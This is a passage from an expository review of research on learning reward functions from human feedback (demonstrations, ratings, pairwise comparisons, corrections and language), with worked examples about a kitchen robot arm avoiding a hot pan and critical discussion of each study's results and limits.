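For ratings and descriptions, the training loss is the squared difference between the predicted reward and the given number. For the other four feedback types, it is −log P, where P is the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the recorded choice. Demonstrations are therefore also treated as comparisons, in which they are set against random behaviour. Metz and colleagues tried using other imperfect clips instead of random behaviour, but that worked less well.

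Each piece of "descriptive" feedback is a number attached to a group of similar states and actions, such as the average reward of moments when the body leans at a certain angle while pushing off with one leg. It contains no language, so the study doesn't test whether people should explain what they want in words. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that this feedback would be difficult to collect from people, who would first need a way to understand what a group of states has in common.

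Each reward model learned from 10,000 pieces of one kind of feedback, and a new system then learned to act by reinforcement learning, using that model as its reward. In three environments, some kinds of feedback led to behaviour as good as the expert's. In others, such as the ant and a simulated swimmer, the results were much worse than with the true reward. Descriptions and descriptive comparisons generally worked best, but demonstrations worked best for the swimmer. Other kinds of feedback often matched ordinary comparisons and sometimes beat them.

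The study does not show that comparisons are a poor use of a person's time, because it gave every kind of feedback the same number of answers even though a demonstration takes more work than a click. Some kinds of answers also gave the learner far more detail than others. For example, 10,000 comparisons can carry at most 10,000 bits, while 10,000 ratings on a ten-point scale can carry about 33,000. A description gives an exact average for a specific kind of moment, whereas a comparison only shows which of two whole clips was better.

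When Metz and colleagues reduced the amount of feedback, all six kinds performed worse. Comparisons were relatively efficient with few answers, while ratings and descriptions got noticeably worse. The drop for descriptions may be partly due to the method, because the smaller sets were samples from the 10,000 original groups. With only a few hundred descriptions, a designer would form larger groups that covered more of the behaviour.

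The answers in these tests were free of errors. To introduce errors, the team added noise to the true rewards before producing ratings, comparisons and descriptions, which made comparisons between similar clips the most likely to flip. For demonstrations, they added noise to the recorded states and actions. They then measured how well each learned reward function still correlated with the true one.

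Ratings and comparisons started with high correlations, but these fell more as the noise increased. Descriptions were more stable. Demonstrations had a low correlation from the start and changed less. Noise had a less consistent effect on behaviour, and moderate noise sometimes improved it, especially for corrections. Metz and colleagues suspect that noise stops the reward model from giving too much weight to tiny differences between clips. Descriptions seemed the most robust, since noise strongly affected the resulting behaviour only in the swimmer environment.

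These findings probably understate the problems people would cause. The noise in the comparisons rarely flips a choice between a very good clip and a very bad one, but a misclick can. The noise in the demonstrations also differs from the owner's slip across the pan, because the team added random disturbances to a finished expert movement rather than having a clumsy demonstrator steer the body.

Another surprising result was that a higher correlation between the learned and true rewards did not reliably produce better behaviour. Learned rewards that correlated well led to mediocre behaviour for the ant, whereas systems came close to expert performance for the humanoid despite lower correlations, particularly when they had learned from demonstrations.

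Combining the six kinds of feedback might help if they have different strengths. Metz and colleagues averaged the six reward models, and in another version gave more weight to the models that were more certain. The combination matched the best single kind in the running "half-cheetah" environment, but was average or worse in a walking task. In earlier trials with the half-cheetah, every pair that left out corrections did better than either of its members alone. So it seems to matter which kinds are combined, and including all of them can let a weak one make the combination worse.

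### When to stop asking

A robot that can ask for feedback also needs to know when it has enough. Bıyık and colleagues use information gain for this too, so that the robot stops when further questions have too little to teach. Larian, Belsare and colleagues, in *Learner and Teacher Perspectives on Learning Rewards*, test whether uncertainty about the reward function is the right thing to watch. The alternative is to watch regret, the reward lost by acting on what the robot has learned so far:

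normalised regret = (V_best − V_robot) / (V_best − V_random)

V is the expected total reward, calculated separately for the best possible behaviour, the robot's current behaviour and random behaviour. A regret of 0 means that the robot can't do any better, and a regret of 1 means that it does no better than acting at random. The robot doesn't know the true reward function, so it calculates the regret for many reward functions that fit the feedback. It stops when a large enough share of them, such as 90% or 95%, give a regret below a chosen limit.

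In the spoon example, the robot has about 1.3 of its original 1.58 bits of uncertainty left after the good demonstration, so it would keep asking under a rule based on uncertainty. But the short detour is the best path for both w = 2 and w = 4, which together have a probability of 93%. The robot can therefore stop if it needs to be 90% sure that its behaviour is right, but it has to ask another question if it needs to be 95% sure.

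That judgement applies only to this stove. If the quickest way round another pan takes 9 seconds, an owner with w = 2 wants the arm to go straight across, while an owner with w = 4 wants it to go round. A robot that had stopped asking questions early would then have to start again.

Larian and colleagues tested the rules in a simulated gridworld, where a robot moves between squares. They averaged the results over 20 runs. Each run used one type of feedback, with up to 15 demonstrations or up to 40 comparisons, corrections or emergency stops, in which the person halts the robot partway.

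| Feedback | What happened to the upper estimate of regret |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Fell almost to zero after 4 |
| Corrections | Fell faster and further than with comparisons |
| Comparisons | Fell at first, then levelled off above zero |
| Emergency stops | Fluctuated without settling |

This differs from the theoretical order for complete sets of answers, in which comparisons come first, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops. With only a few dozen answers, it matters more that a demonstration ranks the chosen path against every alternative, while a comparison ranks it against only one.

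The experiment doesn't show how demonstrations would fare against well-chosen comparisons, because the robot didn't pick the questions. The simulated demonstrations also followed optimal paths, which is an optimistic assumption about people steering a real arm.

Larian and colleagues judged the stopping rules by their F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and missed opportunities to stop. The regret rule beat the uncertainty rule for all four kinds of feedback. A third rule, which stops when the robot's behaviour no longer changes, scored slightly higher than the regret rule with emergency stops (0.07 against 0.05), but neither was of much use there.

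### What the robot gets from each

Demonstrations are the quickest way to get a robot to behave acceptably. Four demonstrations were enough in the gridworld, and the simulated humanoid moved almost as well as the expert even though its learned reward function poorly matched the true one. A demonstration includes a complete solution, so it shows both the goal and how to reach it, unlike a choice between two successful paths.

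A robot can perform the demonstrated task well without knowing why the person acted as they did, and then have little to guide it when the layout changes. Metz and colleagues also did not expect their systems to surpass the experts easily, because the learned rewards are well defined only for behaviour similar to the clips.

Comparisons are better for finding out how much a person values one quality relative to another. The robot can construct a pair of paths so that the person's choice between them distinguishes w = 2 from w = 4, whereas a person giving a demonstration doesn't know which values the robot is still unsure about. Comparisons are therefore a natural next step after demonstrations, to correct for clumsy movements and settle the trade-offs that the demonstrations left open.

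Rankings provide the same kind of information as comparisons, but more of it per answer. They can save a lot of time when people can take in each option at a glance, as with words. It is still unclear whether they help with long robot videos.

Demonstrations, comparisons and rankings can't introduce a consideration that the system has no way to represent. Suppose the designer gave the robot two features, travel time and time above the pan, but the owner worries about the arm's sleeve catching the pan's handle. Her demonstrations and choices will only shift the weights on those two features. More answers would reduce the uncertainty in the robot's estimates of those weights without revealing the missing feature.

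## Teaching by chat and teaching by demonstration

An owner who worries that the robot arm's sleeve will catch the pan's handle can say so, but this helps only if she and the robot both know what "sleeve" refers to. *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) tested how much teaching depends on such common ground. In the experiment, people taught other people by chat or by demonstration, so the results don't depend on how well a program reads English.

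### A game with hidden points

The learner had 8 seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect coloured shapes, each worth between −10 and 10 points. Every level had 20 shapes, five in each corner, and the learner only had time to reach one corner. Circles added points and squares subtracted them, with the amount set by colour, while triangles were worth nothing. For half of the players, a pink circle was worth 8 to 10 points and a turquoise one much less. The learner saw the shapes and colours but not the points, so had to learn a reward function from the teacher.

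The teacher watched the learner play and could see what every object was worth. After each of the ten rounds, chat teachers could write as much as they liked, but the learner couldn't reply. Demonstration teachers replayed the same level under the same time limit while the learner watched. Their own points didn't count, so they could pick up a bad object to teach the learner something.

Sumers and colleagues varied what the teacher could see. Teachers with full visibility saw the shapes and colours as well as the points. Those with partial visibility saw only the points, so they might know that an object was worth 9 without knowing that the learner saw a pink circle. Two more groups played alone for comparison. One saw the points directly, and the other saw only the shapes and colours and had to learn from the score after each round.

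The team recruited 547 people online and analysed the results of 164 pairs and 111 solo players. The highest possible score was 186. The last column shows each score on a scale from no teaching (0%) to seeing the points directly (100%).

| Condition | Pairs or players | Mean score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, saw the points | 56 | 168 | 100% |
| Demonstration, partial visibility | 47 | 105 | 42% |
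| Chat, full visibility | 42 | 100 | 38% |
| Demonstration, full visibility | 36 | 98 | 36% |
| Chat, partial visibility | 39 | 59 | 0% |
| Alone, saw shapes and colours | 55 | 59 | 0% |

When chat teachers couldn't see the shapes and colours, their pairs scored 41 points lower, no better than learners with no teacher. Demonstration pairs scored 7 points higher in the same condition, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

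The teachers' wording helps to explain this. Words for shapes and colours made up about 24% of what chat teachers wrote with full visibility, but only 2% with partial visibility. Teachers with partial visibility wrote about positions and numbers instead, for example that the top left corner was the best. Such remarks help little in the next round, when the corners hold different objects.

Teachers who gave demonstrations didn't have this problem. Most of them just played as well as they could, which didn't require seeing the colours. The learner could see the colours and work out what the collected objects had in common.

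When teachers had full visibility, chat and demonstration produced almost equal scores, but the learners learned different things. Sumers and colleagues estimated a reward function from each learner's choices in the last three rounds, much as inverse reinforcement learning does. Learners who had watched demonstrations put more weight on circles in general. Only learners whose chat teachers had full visibility gave pink circles about the right weight. A learner who sees a teacher collect three circles and score 18 can't tell that two were worth 8 each and one was worth 2, but a teacher can give the exact values in chat.

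However, many chat teachers named the pink circles immediately and mentioned only later, if at all, that triangles were worthless. Their learners could know one part of the rule precisely without knowing the rest.

Sumers and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between robustness and precision. Language is more precise when it succeeds, but demonstration still works when the teacher and learner perceive different things. The experiment tested only one kind of mismatch, in which the teacher lacked features that the learner could see. The result therefore supports using demonstrations when an owner doesn't know how her robot represents the kitchen, but not when the robot can't represent something she cares about, such as its sleeve.

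### When language wins

In the 2020 game, the precision of language earned no extra points. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Show or tell?*, looked for conditions in which it would help, starting with the complexity of the rule. Objects were now blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow, which made eight kinds, each worth either +1 or −1.

The complexity of a rule is roughly the number of features mentioned in its shortest statement. "Blue objects are good" has a complexity of 1, and "solid pink objects and hollow blue objects are good" has a complexity of 4. The hardest rules had a complexity of 6. All teachers could see the features and the values. After ten rounds, the learners in 208 pairs judged each of the eight kinds good or bad, or said they didn't know.

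Learners taught by chat gave more correct answers than those taught by demonstration, and their lead grew as the rule became more complex. The team's regression coefficients imply the following odds of a correct answer with chat, relative to demonstration.

| Complexity of the rule | Odds with chat, relative to demonstration |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 times |
| 4 | 2.3 times |
| 6 | 3.6 times |

For example, if a learner had a 60% chance of judging an object correctly after demonstrations, multiplying the odds by 2.3 would raise that chance to 78%. These figures are smoothed because the regression assumes the advantage changes steadily with complexity.

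Demonstration learners also tended to infer too simple a rule. A learner who sees the teacher collect mostly triangles may conclude that all triangles are good and everything else is bad. The difference between the two methods was small, about half a unit of complexity on average, and only just statistically significant. It still matters for preferences with exceptions, such as "keep clear of the pan unless it has cooled". The exception adds a second feature to the rule, and a learner who looks for the simplest explanation may leave that feature out.

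In a second experiment with 284 pairs, Sumers and colleagues used only the rules of complexity 1 and 4, and hid the shapes, colours and fill from some of the teachers. All groups managed to teach the simple rule. Only chat teachers who could see the features taught the harder rule well. Chat teachers who couldn't see them did badly, while hiding the features made little difference to demonstrations.

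The chat teachers without features wrote more than the others. One of them listed the value of every object in every round, which in principle gives the learner more information than a demonstration. So these teachers were limited by lacking the words to state a rule that would still hold in the next level, not by how much information a message could carry.

Language therefore worked better than demonstration when the rule combined several features and both people could name them. This may not extend to every preference about a robot's behaviour. Sumers and colleagues point out that people still teach dance, cooking and sport by demonstration, although these fields have large specialised vocabularies. An owner may likewise find it easier to show how gently a robot arm should put down a glass than to describe it.

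### Teaching without a shared vocabulary

Everyone in these experiments already spoke English, so it is hard to tell whether language is a better way to teach or people just have more practice with it. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (Yu, Goodman and Mu, 2023) addressed this with pairs of neural networks that started with no shared vocabulary. The teacher network receives the number of points that each colour and each shape is worth. The student has to pick the object worth the most points out of three.

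In the language version, the teacher network sends up to ten symbols from a vocabulary of 80. The symbols acquire meaning only through training. In the demonstration version, it sends two examples, each consisting of three objects and the best choice among them. The two networks trained together on 128,000 games. Yu and colleagues then tested them on assignments of points that had not appeared in training.

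Yu and colleagues made the task harder by adding colours and shapes. With three of each, students did better with demonstrations. With four, five or six of each, they did better with language, and demonstrations worked less well as the task got harder. The language messages could carry more information than two demonstrations, but the researchers report the same main pattern with other message lengths and numbers of demonstrations.

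Language also worked better than demonstration when the teacher network had seen few assignments in training. With only 5% of them, students taught by language still did well above chance, while those taught by demonstration did no better than chance. In one such run, the teacher used only two different messages for all the assignments, so each message can only have conveyed a rough generalisation, such as which colours tend to be good.

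Demonstrations may also have had an advantage on the easy task because its training data was far less varied, which is a particular disadvantage for networks that have to invent a language. Three colours and three shapes allow only 36 assignments of points, of which the networks trained on about 29, while four colours and four shapes allow 576. On the easy task, the language pair matched the demonstration pair on the training assignments but did worse on new ones, which suggests that it had memorised the training set.

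People who already share a language don't have that disadvantage. In the 2023 experiments with people, demonstration had no clear advantage even for the simplest rule. Yu and colleagues present their result for easy tasks as a prediction about people without established conventions. The 2023 experiments couldn't test that prediction.

The simulation shows that the advantage of language on harder tasks can arise without English or any of the concepts people have built into it, but it can't show how large the advantage is for people. The networks trained together for far longer than an owner and her robot would, and sending a message took them no time or effort. They also lacked the understanding of other people's goals that helps a person see the purpose of a demonstration.

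### What teachers write

A robot that learns from chat has to deal with whatever people write. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) recorded 104 pairs playing ten rounds of a similar game. All the teachers used chat and could see both the objects and their points. A classifier sorted the teachers' remarks into three kinds.

| Kind of remark | Share of rounds with at least one | Example | Objects it is about |
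|---|---|---|---|
| Praise or criticism | 63% | "Not a good move" | those the learner has just collected |
| Description | 34% | "I think Yellow is bad" | all those with the named feature |
| Instruction | 6% | "Top left would have been better" | those in the named corner |

Teachers who could write anything in a chat box often wrote messages that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button could have conveyed. The amount of information a sentence can carry is therefore a poor guide to how much people will put in it. Teachers started with descriptions and moved towards praise as their learners improved and there was less left to explain.

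To infer a reward function from these remarks, a program first scores how positive each one is. It then treats the score as a noisy measurement of what the objects in question are worth on average:

sentiment = f · w + noise

Here w lists the unknown worth of each kind of object, and f lists the share of each kind among the objects the remark is about. The program starts with an estimate of 0 for every kind and updates these estimates with Bayes' rule after each remark.

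Suppose a learner collects two pink squares and a blue triangle, and the teacher writes "good job", which the program scores as +8. With the settings that Sumers and colleagues used, the program estimates that pink squares are worth 9.3 and blue triangles 4.6. If the teacher had written "pink squares are good" with the same score, the estimates would be 7.8 and 0. The program applies praise to everything the learner collected, even if the teacher was pleased despite the triangle, but applies a description only to the objects it mentions.

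The team built three learners. The "literal" one works as just described. The "pragmatic" one adds two assumptions about how people talk: a bare mention such as "pink circles" is approval, and features the teacher leaves out aren't worth pursuing. The third is a small neural network trained on the recorded games. Another 148 people then each taught one of the three.

| Learner | Mean share of the highest possible score |
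|---|---|
| Human | 44.3% |
| Pragmatic program | 42.8% |
| Neural network | 35.0% |
| Literal program | 34.7% |

The pragmatic program nearly matched human learners, although the humans saw their score after each round and the programs did not. The pragmatic program differed from the literal one only in its assumptions about what people leave unsaid, which improved its performance by about 8 percentage points. A learner can therefore learn more from a sentence by also considering why the teacher said that and nothing else.

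*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* also reports a test that compares the kinds of remark by giving the programs only one kind at a time. The remarks were drawn at random from the recorded games, along with the play they referred to. After each remark, the program played 100 new levels. The table gives the average share of the highest possible score over ten remarks.

| Program | Praise or criticism | Description | Instruction |
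|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 38.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |
| Pragmatic | 50.4% | 58.2% | 31.7% |

Descriptions worked best, especially for the pragmatic program. Instructions did much worse, probably because a corner holds five objects and an instruction doesn't specify which of them make that corner a good choice. Instructions might do better in a task where the right action is easier to name.

The figures for praise are probably too favourable, because the programs received it alongside the play of human learners, many of whom had already worked out much of the rule. "Good job" after a good round amounts to a demonstration labelled as good. A program that is still playing badly would give its teacher fewer good rounds to praise.

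The neural network performed especially poorly on negative descriptions, such as a remark that a colour is bad, because they were rare in its training data. Constraints often take this form. But the network was trained on only 388 rounds of play, and a current language model would be unlikely to misinterpret such a simple sentence.

### Who has to work out the rule

In their 2020 study, Sumers and colleagues suggested that the two methods differ in who has to do more of the inference. A demonstration is easy for the teacher, who only has to play well, but the learner has to work out why the teacher made those choices. Language is harder for the teacher, who has to guess what the learner doesn't know and find words for it. The study's scores fit this account but don't test it, because they don't measure how hard either person found the task.

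The 2023 study asked both players how difficult the game was, and the answers support only half of the explanation. With the harder rule, teachers in the demonstration groups found the game easy and learners found it hard, as predicted. In the chat groups, teachers and learners both found the game easy when the teacher could see the features, which gave them something shared to talk about, and hard when the teacher couldn't. Chat therefore did not shift the burden from learner to teacher. However, these ratings may partly reflect how well people thought they were doing rather than how hard they had to think.

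Chopra, Tessler and Goodman (2019) ran a different test in *The First Crank of the Cultural Ratchet*, where teachers had to discover the rule before explaining it. They paired up 224 people. In each round, the teacher clicked through 50 pictures of creatures to learn which ones belonged to an invented species. The teacher then explained the species to a student in a two-way chat, and both sorted 50 new creatures without consulting each other.

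Students were only 5.3 percentage points less accurate than teachers, although they had seen no labelled examples. On average, explaining a species took 57 seconds less than learning it from the pictures. That saving is uncertain because teachers had to click on all 50 pictures, even if they needed fewer.

The students also inherited their teachers' mistakes. A student's answers differed from their own teacher's on 11.1 of the 50 creatures, compared with 13.5 for other teachers of the same species. This supports the idea that the teacher can generalise from the examples and pass the result to the student through language.

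Whether that is a burden depends on what the teacher already knows. In the games by Sumers and colleagues, teachers could see every object's value and only had to put the pattern into words. An owner who knows she wants the arm to avoid hot pans is in a similar position. If she only feels that some movements are wrong, she is more like the teachers in the study by Chopra and colleagues and has to find the rule before she can state it. If she gave a demonstration instead, she could leave the robot to find the rule.

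A demonstrator can also make the learner's job easier. In *Showing versus doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues found that people systematically change how they perform a task when they mean to teach it. Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had people make necklaces to teach patterns that a learner could reuse, and the necklaces were simpler than expected. But in the 2023 game, most teachers showed the best way to play and left the learner to work out why it was best, with 75% of demonstrations earning the maximum score for the level.

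Sumers and colleagues suggested in 2020 that teachers could begin with demonstrations to show the general behaviour and then correct specific misunderstandings in words. The learner could use the correction to work out which of several plausible rules explains the demonstration. Their experiments didn't test this combination, since each teacher could use only one method.

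## Language against pairwise comparisons: a kitchen robot and a mushroom game

The games with hidden points tested language against demonstrations. Designers more often rely on comparisons, so they are more likely to ask whether a system learns more from a remark than from a comparison. Two research groups have tested this with people. One replaced comparisons with remarks, while the other kept the comparisons and asked people to explain their choices.

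### Turning a remark into a comparison

In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) taught a robot arm with remarks like "move farther from the stove". They call this comparative language feedback because the user asks for more or less of something relative to the clip they have just watched. Hirota and colleagues reported the same user studies in their 2025 paper and added active querying, so the two papers aren't independent tests.

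The system first needs a shared space for movements and sentences. One encoder turns a clip into a list of numbers, φ. Another, based on an existing language model called T5, turns a sentence into a list of the same length, ψ. Each training example has two clips, A and B, and a sentence describing how B differs from A. The sentence doesn't express a preference. "Move faster" is the right label whenever B is faster, even if every user would want the arm to slow down. Training adjusts the encoders to make this probability high:

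P(sentence fits the change from A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−ψ · (φ_B − φ_A)))

The product ψ · (φ_B − φ_A) is large when the sentence and the change from A to B point in the same direction. Yang and colleagues at first trained only the movement encoder, not T5. Training T5 as well raised the encoders' accuracy by about 9 percentage points in both simulated environments.

A user then watches one clip and types a remark. Adding ψ to φ gives the position of an imagined clip that is like the first one but changed as the user asked. This clip need not exist, and the user never sees it. The system assumes that she would prefer it to the clip she watched, so it trains the reward function with the Bradley–Terry model as if she had picked it in an ordinary comparison.

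Up to this point, the remark has produced a single comparison, which can carry at most one bit. Anything more has to come from a second inference. The user could have asked for any change but chose to mention the stove, so more distance from the stove would probably improve the clip more than the other changes would. The system samples k other remarks, works out which imagined clip each would lead to, and adds a preference for the requested clip over each of these:

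loss for one remark = −log P(φ + ψ preferred to φ) − (δ/k) · Σ log P(φ + ψ preferred to φ + ψ′)

Here ψ′ stands for each of the sampled remarks in turn, and δ sets how much weight the second inference gets.

For example, suppose the space has only two directions, distance from the pan and speed, and the reward is a weighted sum of the two. "Farther from the pan" is one step in the first direction, and "faster" is one step in the second. The owner says "farther from the pan", and the robot considers three equally likely pairs of weights.

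| Weight on distance | Weight on speed | Probability after the first inference | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 41.7% | 75.2% |
| 1 | 2 | 34.6% | 19.1% |
| 0 | 2 | 23.7% | 5.8% |

The first inference removes only 0.04 bits of uncertainty, because all three owners would accept more distance or at least not mind it. Both inferences together remove 0.58 bits. The real system trains a neural network instead of updating three probabilities, but its loss favors the same conclusions. Hirota and colleagues found in simulation that the two parts of the loss worked better together than either alone.

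The second inference can also go wrong. With a weighted sum, φ cancels out of the comparison, so the system ignores what the user was watching when she spoke. Suppose the arm is well clear of the pan but moves very slowly. A user who cares mostly about the pan will still say "faster", because speed is the only thing wrong, and the robot will infer that she cares more about speed. Over many random clips this should partly even out, since the arm will pass close to the pan in some of them. A neural network can also learn that extra distance stops mattering once the arm is far enough away, though a handful of remarks provides little evidence of this.

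The robot can also use the shared space without learning a reward function. It looks through its stored clips for one that differs from the current clip in the way the user asked, shows it, and waits for the next remark. In 100 simulated runs of 15 rounds each, this steadily improved the movement but never reached the best one. The method uses only the latest remark, so it can alternate between two good clips. Training a reward function on all the remarks so far avoids this.

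### Ten users and a hot pan

For their user study, Yang and colleagues gave a real robot arm the task from the spoon example, with the spoon hanging on the wall above the pan. They collected 321 clips of the arm and 496 sentences to train and test the encoders, plus another 32 clips to show to users.

Ten people used both methods, half starting with language and half with comparisons. They answered 20 questions with each method, all about randomly chosen clips. For a language question they watched one clip and typed a remark, and for a comparison they watched two clips and picked one. After every five questions, they gave a rating from 1 to 5 to the clip that the learned reward function scored highest.

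Language did better than pairwise comparisons on most measures. Users' survey ratings, on questions such as how quickly the robot adapted and how its learning affected their trust in it, were 23.9% higher on average. Users also took 11.3% less time per question, including the time spent typing. They rated the robot's best clip significantly higher over the whole session (p < 0.05).

| Aspect | Satisfied with language | Satisfied with comparisons |
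|---|---|---|
| Time efficiency | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Adaptability | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Convenience | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

With ten people, a difference of two in convenience could easily be due to chance, while a difference of eight in time efficiency is hard to explain that way. But a saving of 11.3% seems too small to produce such a lopsided vote. Users may have been judging how much the robot seemed to learn from each answer, or how tedious it was to watch a second clip.

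The saving is also small given that language users watched half as many clips, so thinking of a remark and typing it must have taken up much of the time they saved by skipping the second clip. Time per question also varied more with language than with comparisons, partly because some users typed long sentences. Hirota and colleagues expect spoken remarks to save more time.

A comparison doesn't always need two new clips, because the robot could show one and ask whether it was better than the previous one. This would halve the viewing time even without language feedback, but users would have to remember the previous clip. The study can't separate the benefit of speaking from the benefit of watching less.

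The number of clips users watched may also have affected their ratings. In the language condition, the average rating fell between the 5th and the 10th question, although the robot had more feedback to learn from. Yang and colleagues offer two explanations. The group was small, so the rating after five questions may have been too high by chance. Or users may be more lenient when they have watched fewer clips, and language users had watched only 5 by then, while comparison users had watched 10. If the second explanation is right, leniency would have favoured language throughout the session, because language users had watched half as many clips at every rating. Users also knew which method they had just used when they gave the ratings.

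### A vocabulary prepared in advance

The researchers built the training sentences for the spoon task from three features: the gripper's speed, its distance from the pan, and how well the arm picked up the spoon. A program measured these features in every clip and attached sentences describing the differences. The user instructions gave one example remark for each feature: "move faster", "avoid the pan better" and "be more adept at picking up the spoon".

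Like chat teachers who could see the shapes and colours in the hidden-points game, the users therefore knew which words the learner could connect to what it saw. The instructions also told them to aim for a robot that avoided the pan, for safety, so only their preferences about speed were their own. Most of them also knew the field. On average, they were 24 years old and rated their experience with machine learning at 4.1 out of 5, and seven had interacted with a robot before.

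An owner at home wouldn't have this help. If she typed that the arm's sleeve might catch on the handle, the encoder would still return a list of numbers, as it does for any sentence. The system would probably represent her worry as some mixture of its three features, without warning her that it had misinterpreted the sentence. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the model is limited to objects in its training data.

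The system handles only comparative remarks about one feature at a time. Hirota and colleagues give "Be careful around that stove" as an example of ordinary speech it isn't built for. The system also can't store constraints, so it would treat "never go over the pan" much like "avoid the pan better".

Comparisons appear to have used the same movement encoder in these experiments, so they also benefited from the prepared data. But of the two methods, only this form of language learning requires labelled sentences, and the 11.3% saving doesn't count the work of preparing them.

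### Stronger comparisons

Both methods in the user study chose their clips at random. Random selection is a weak way to use comparisons, since much of the research on them is about picking better questions. Hirota and colleagues compared six methods in simulation, but only the language methods used active querying. The experiments therefore show that language beats random comparisons, but they did not test it against well-chosen ones.

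The simulated users also gave language an advantage. The program that wrote their remarks had access to the best possible clip, while real users may not have a perfect clip in mind. For each feature, the program multiplied the current clip's shortfall from the best one by how much the user cared about that feature. The larger the result, the more likely it was to pick that feature. It then took a sentence about the feature from the collection behind the training data. Each remark therefore tended to describe a change that would bring the current clip closer to the best one, whereas a simulated comparison only showed which of two random clips was better.

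Learning an accurate reward function took fewer questions with language than with pairwise comparisons in both simulated environments. With comparisons, the learned reward function kept improving at predicting choices between pairs, but its top-ranked clip got worse. Hirota and colleagues think the function was fitting the user's average preferences at the expense of the extremes. For a robot that only has to perform its single best movement, choosing a poor clip is a more serious failure than mispredicting choices between pairs.

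A better interface can also make comparisons more effective. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) had experts train a simulated one-legged hopper, spending 21 minutes giving feedback with ordinary pairs and 21 minutes with an interactive tool for comparing groups of clips. The trained systems' average reward was 60.9% higher with the group tool (1,043 against 648), though it produced the better system in only seven of ten sessions. The experts' preferences also contained slightly fewer errors with the group tool (10.8% against 12.8%). These results show that people can teach considerably more in the same time without writing anything, but the percentages aren't comparable with those from the kitchen robot, where people rated a different task on a survey.

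Active querying might improve learning from language too. Hirota and colleagues had the robot choose each clip for its expected information gain. Their formula assumes that a remark is more likely the better it matches the difference between the clip on screen and the user's ideal clip. Under this assumption, a user who says "faster" when a slow arm is already clear of the pan needn't care much about speed, so the formula avoids that problem.

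Another ten people tested this on the kitchen robot, answering 20 questions about randomly chosen clips and 20 about actively chosen ones. Survey scores were 8.31% higher with active querying. The ratings of the robot's best clip were also higher, but not by a statistically significant margin (p < 0.33 over all the questions and p < 0.22 after the last one). One likely reason is that there were only 32 clips, so 20 chosen at random would include many of the same ones as 20 chosen actively. Active querying helped more clearly in simulation, with hundreds of clips and 50 questions. The theory may well be right, but the study with people gives little evidence for it.

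### Adding reasons to a comparison

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) kept pairwise comparisons but asked people for more information alongside them. People imagined foraging for mushrooms and chose the tastier of two. Each mushroom had a texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell, each with three possible values. The reward was a weighted sum of these six features.

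In one version of the question, people also said which mushroom was better on each feature. The reward model then learned from both kinds of answer:

loss = (1 − β) · (loss on whole mushrooms) + β · (loss on single features)

Both parts use the Bradley–Terry model, and β = 0.5 worked best. The second part helps because a choice between two mushrooms can have many explanations. If the better one is green and light and the other is red and heavy, the choice alone doesn't show whether colour or weight decided it.

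This only works if the reward breaks down into separate features. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some preferences don't break down this way. Someone may prefer a football to a basketball without a view on how bouncy or large a ball should be.

In another version, people described which features mattered to their choice. The program treats every other feature as irrelevant and creates new training examples on that basis. Suppose a person picks a light, green mushroom over a heavy, red one and mentions only colour. The program swaps the two weights and adds an example in which the person picks a heavy, green mushroom over a light, red one. The two examples favour opposite weights equally, so the loss is lowest when weight has no effect.

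If two mushrooms differ in all six features and the person mentions one, the program can swap the other five in 31 ways, which gives it 31 additional comparisons. If the person mentions three features, it gets seven, and if she mentions all six, it gets none. These comparisons add no information beyond the remark itself. If exactly one of the six features was known to matter, with all six equally likely, naming it would provide 2.6 bits, however many training examples the program made from the remark.

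Peng and colleagues first tested this with simulated users who made no mistakes. They used reward functions that depended on one, three or all six features, and measured how much probability the learned model gave to the truly best mushroom. For a given number of questions, the model was most accurate with comparisons, feature preferences and descriptions together, and least accurate with comparisons alone. Feature preferences and descriptions each helped on their own. The full method's advantage was largest when few features mattered, as expected from the number of possible swaps.

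A second test used real people's remarks about which flight to book, taken from *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*. Many were untidy. One person wrote, "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". GPT-4 turned each remark into a list of eight ones and zeros marking which features mattered, such as price or airline. The full method again learned faster than learning from comparisons alone, across 20 reward functions.

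That list leaves out much of what the person wrote. It records that the length of the stop matters but not that longer is better, which the system has to learn from the comparisons and feature preferences. Peng and colleagues therefore use less of the information in each sentence than Yang and colleagues do, but the language model's task is easier because it only has to recognise the topic.

### What silence means

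Yang and Peng both draw conclusions from what a person leaves out. The idea goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that people expect each other to say what is relevant and no more than is needed. Sumers and colleagues based the pragmatic learner in their 2020 game on these principles.

| System | What it concludes about a feature the person left out |
|---|---|
| Sumers and colleagues | It is worth less than the system thought |
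| Yang and colleagues | Changing it would improve the clip less than the requested change |
| Peng and colleagues | It made no difference to this choice |

Someone may also leave a feature out because both options are equally good on it. Suppose an owner compares two clips that both stay well clear of the pan, and says she chose the first because it was faster. She may still care more about the pan than about speed. Peng and colleagues swap only the values that appear in the pair. Since both clips stay clear of the pan, the swap changes nothing, and the program doesn't wrongly learn that the pan is unimportant. They also considered filling in any possible value, which would create many more examples but would treat the owner's silence as indifference to the pan in general.

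Their version still fails when people forget to mention something that influenced their choice. If smell played a part and the person mentioned only colour, the model learns from the swapped examples that smell doesn't matter. Many chat teachers in the hidden-points game left things out in this way.

*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) describes another way to learn more than a sentence states. An owner who says "keep clear of the pan" reveals part of her reward function directly. If she says "take the wide detour", she only names a movement, and the robot has to work out why she would want it. Earlier systems treated all language as suggesting actions and inferred the reward only from those actions. The model in this paper also learns from direct descriptions of the reward.

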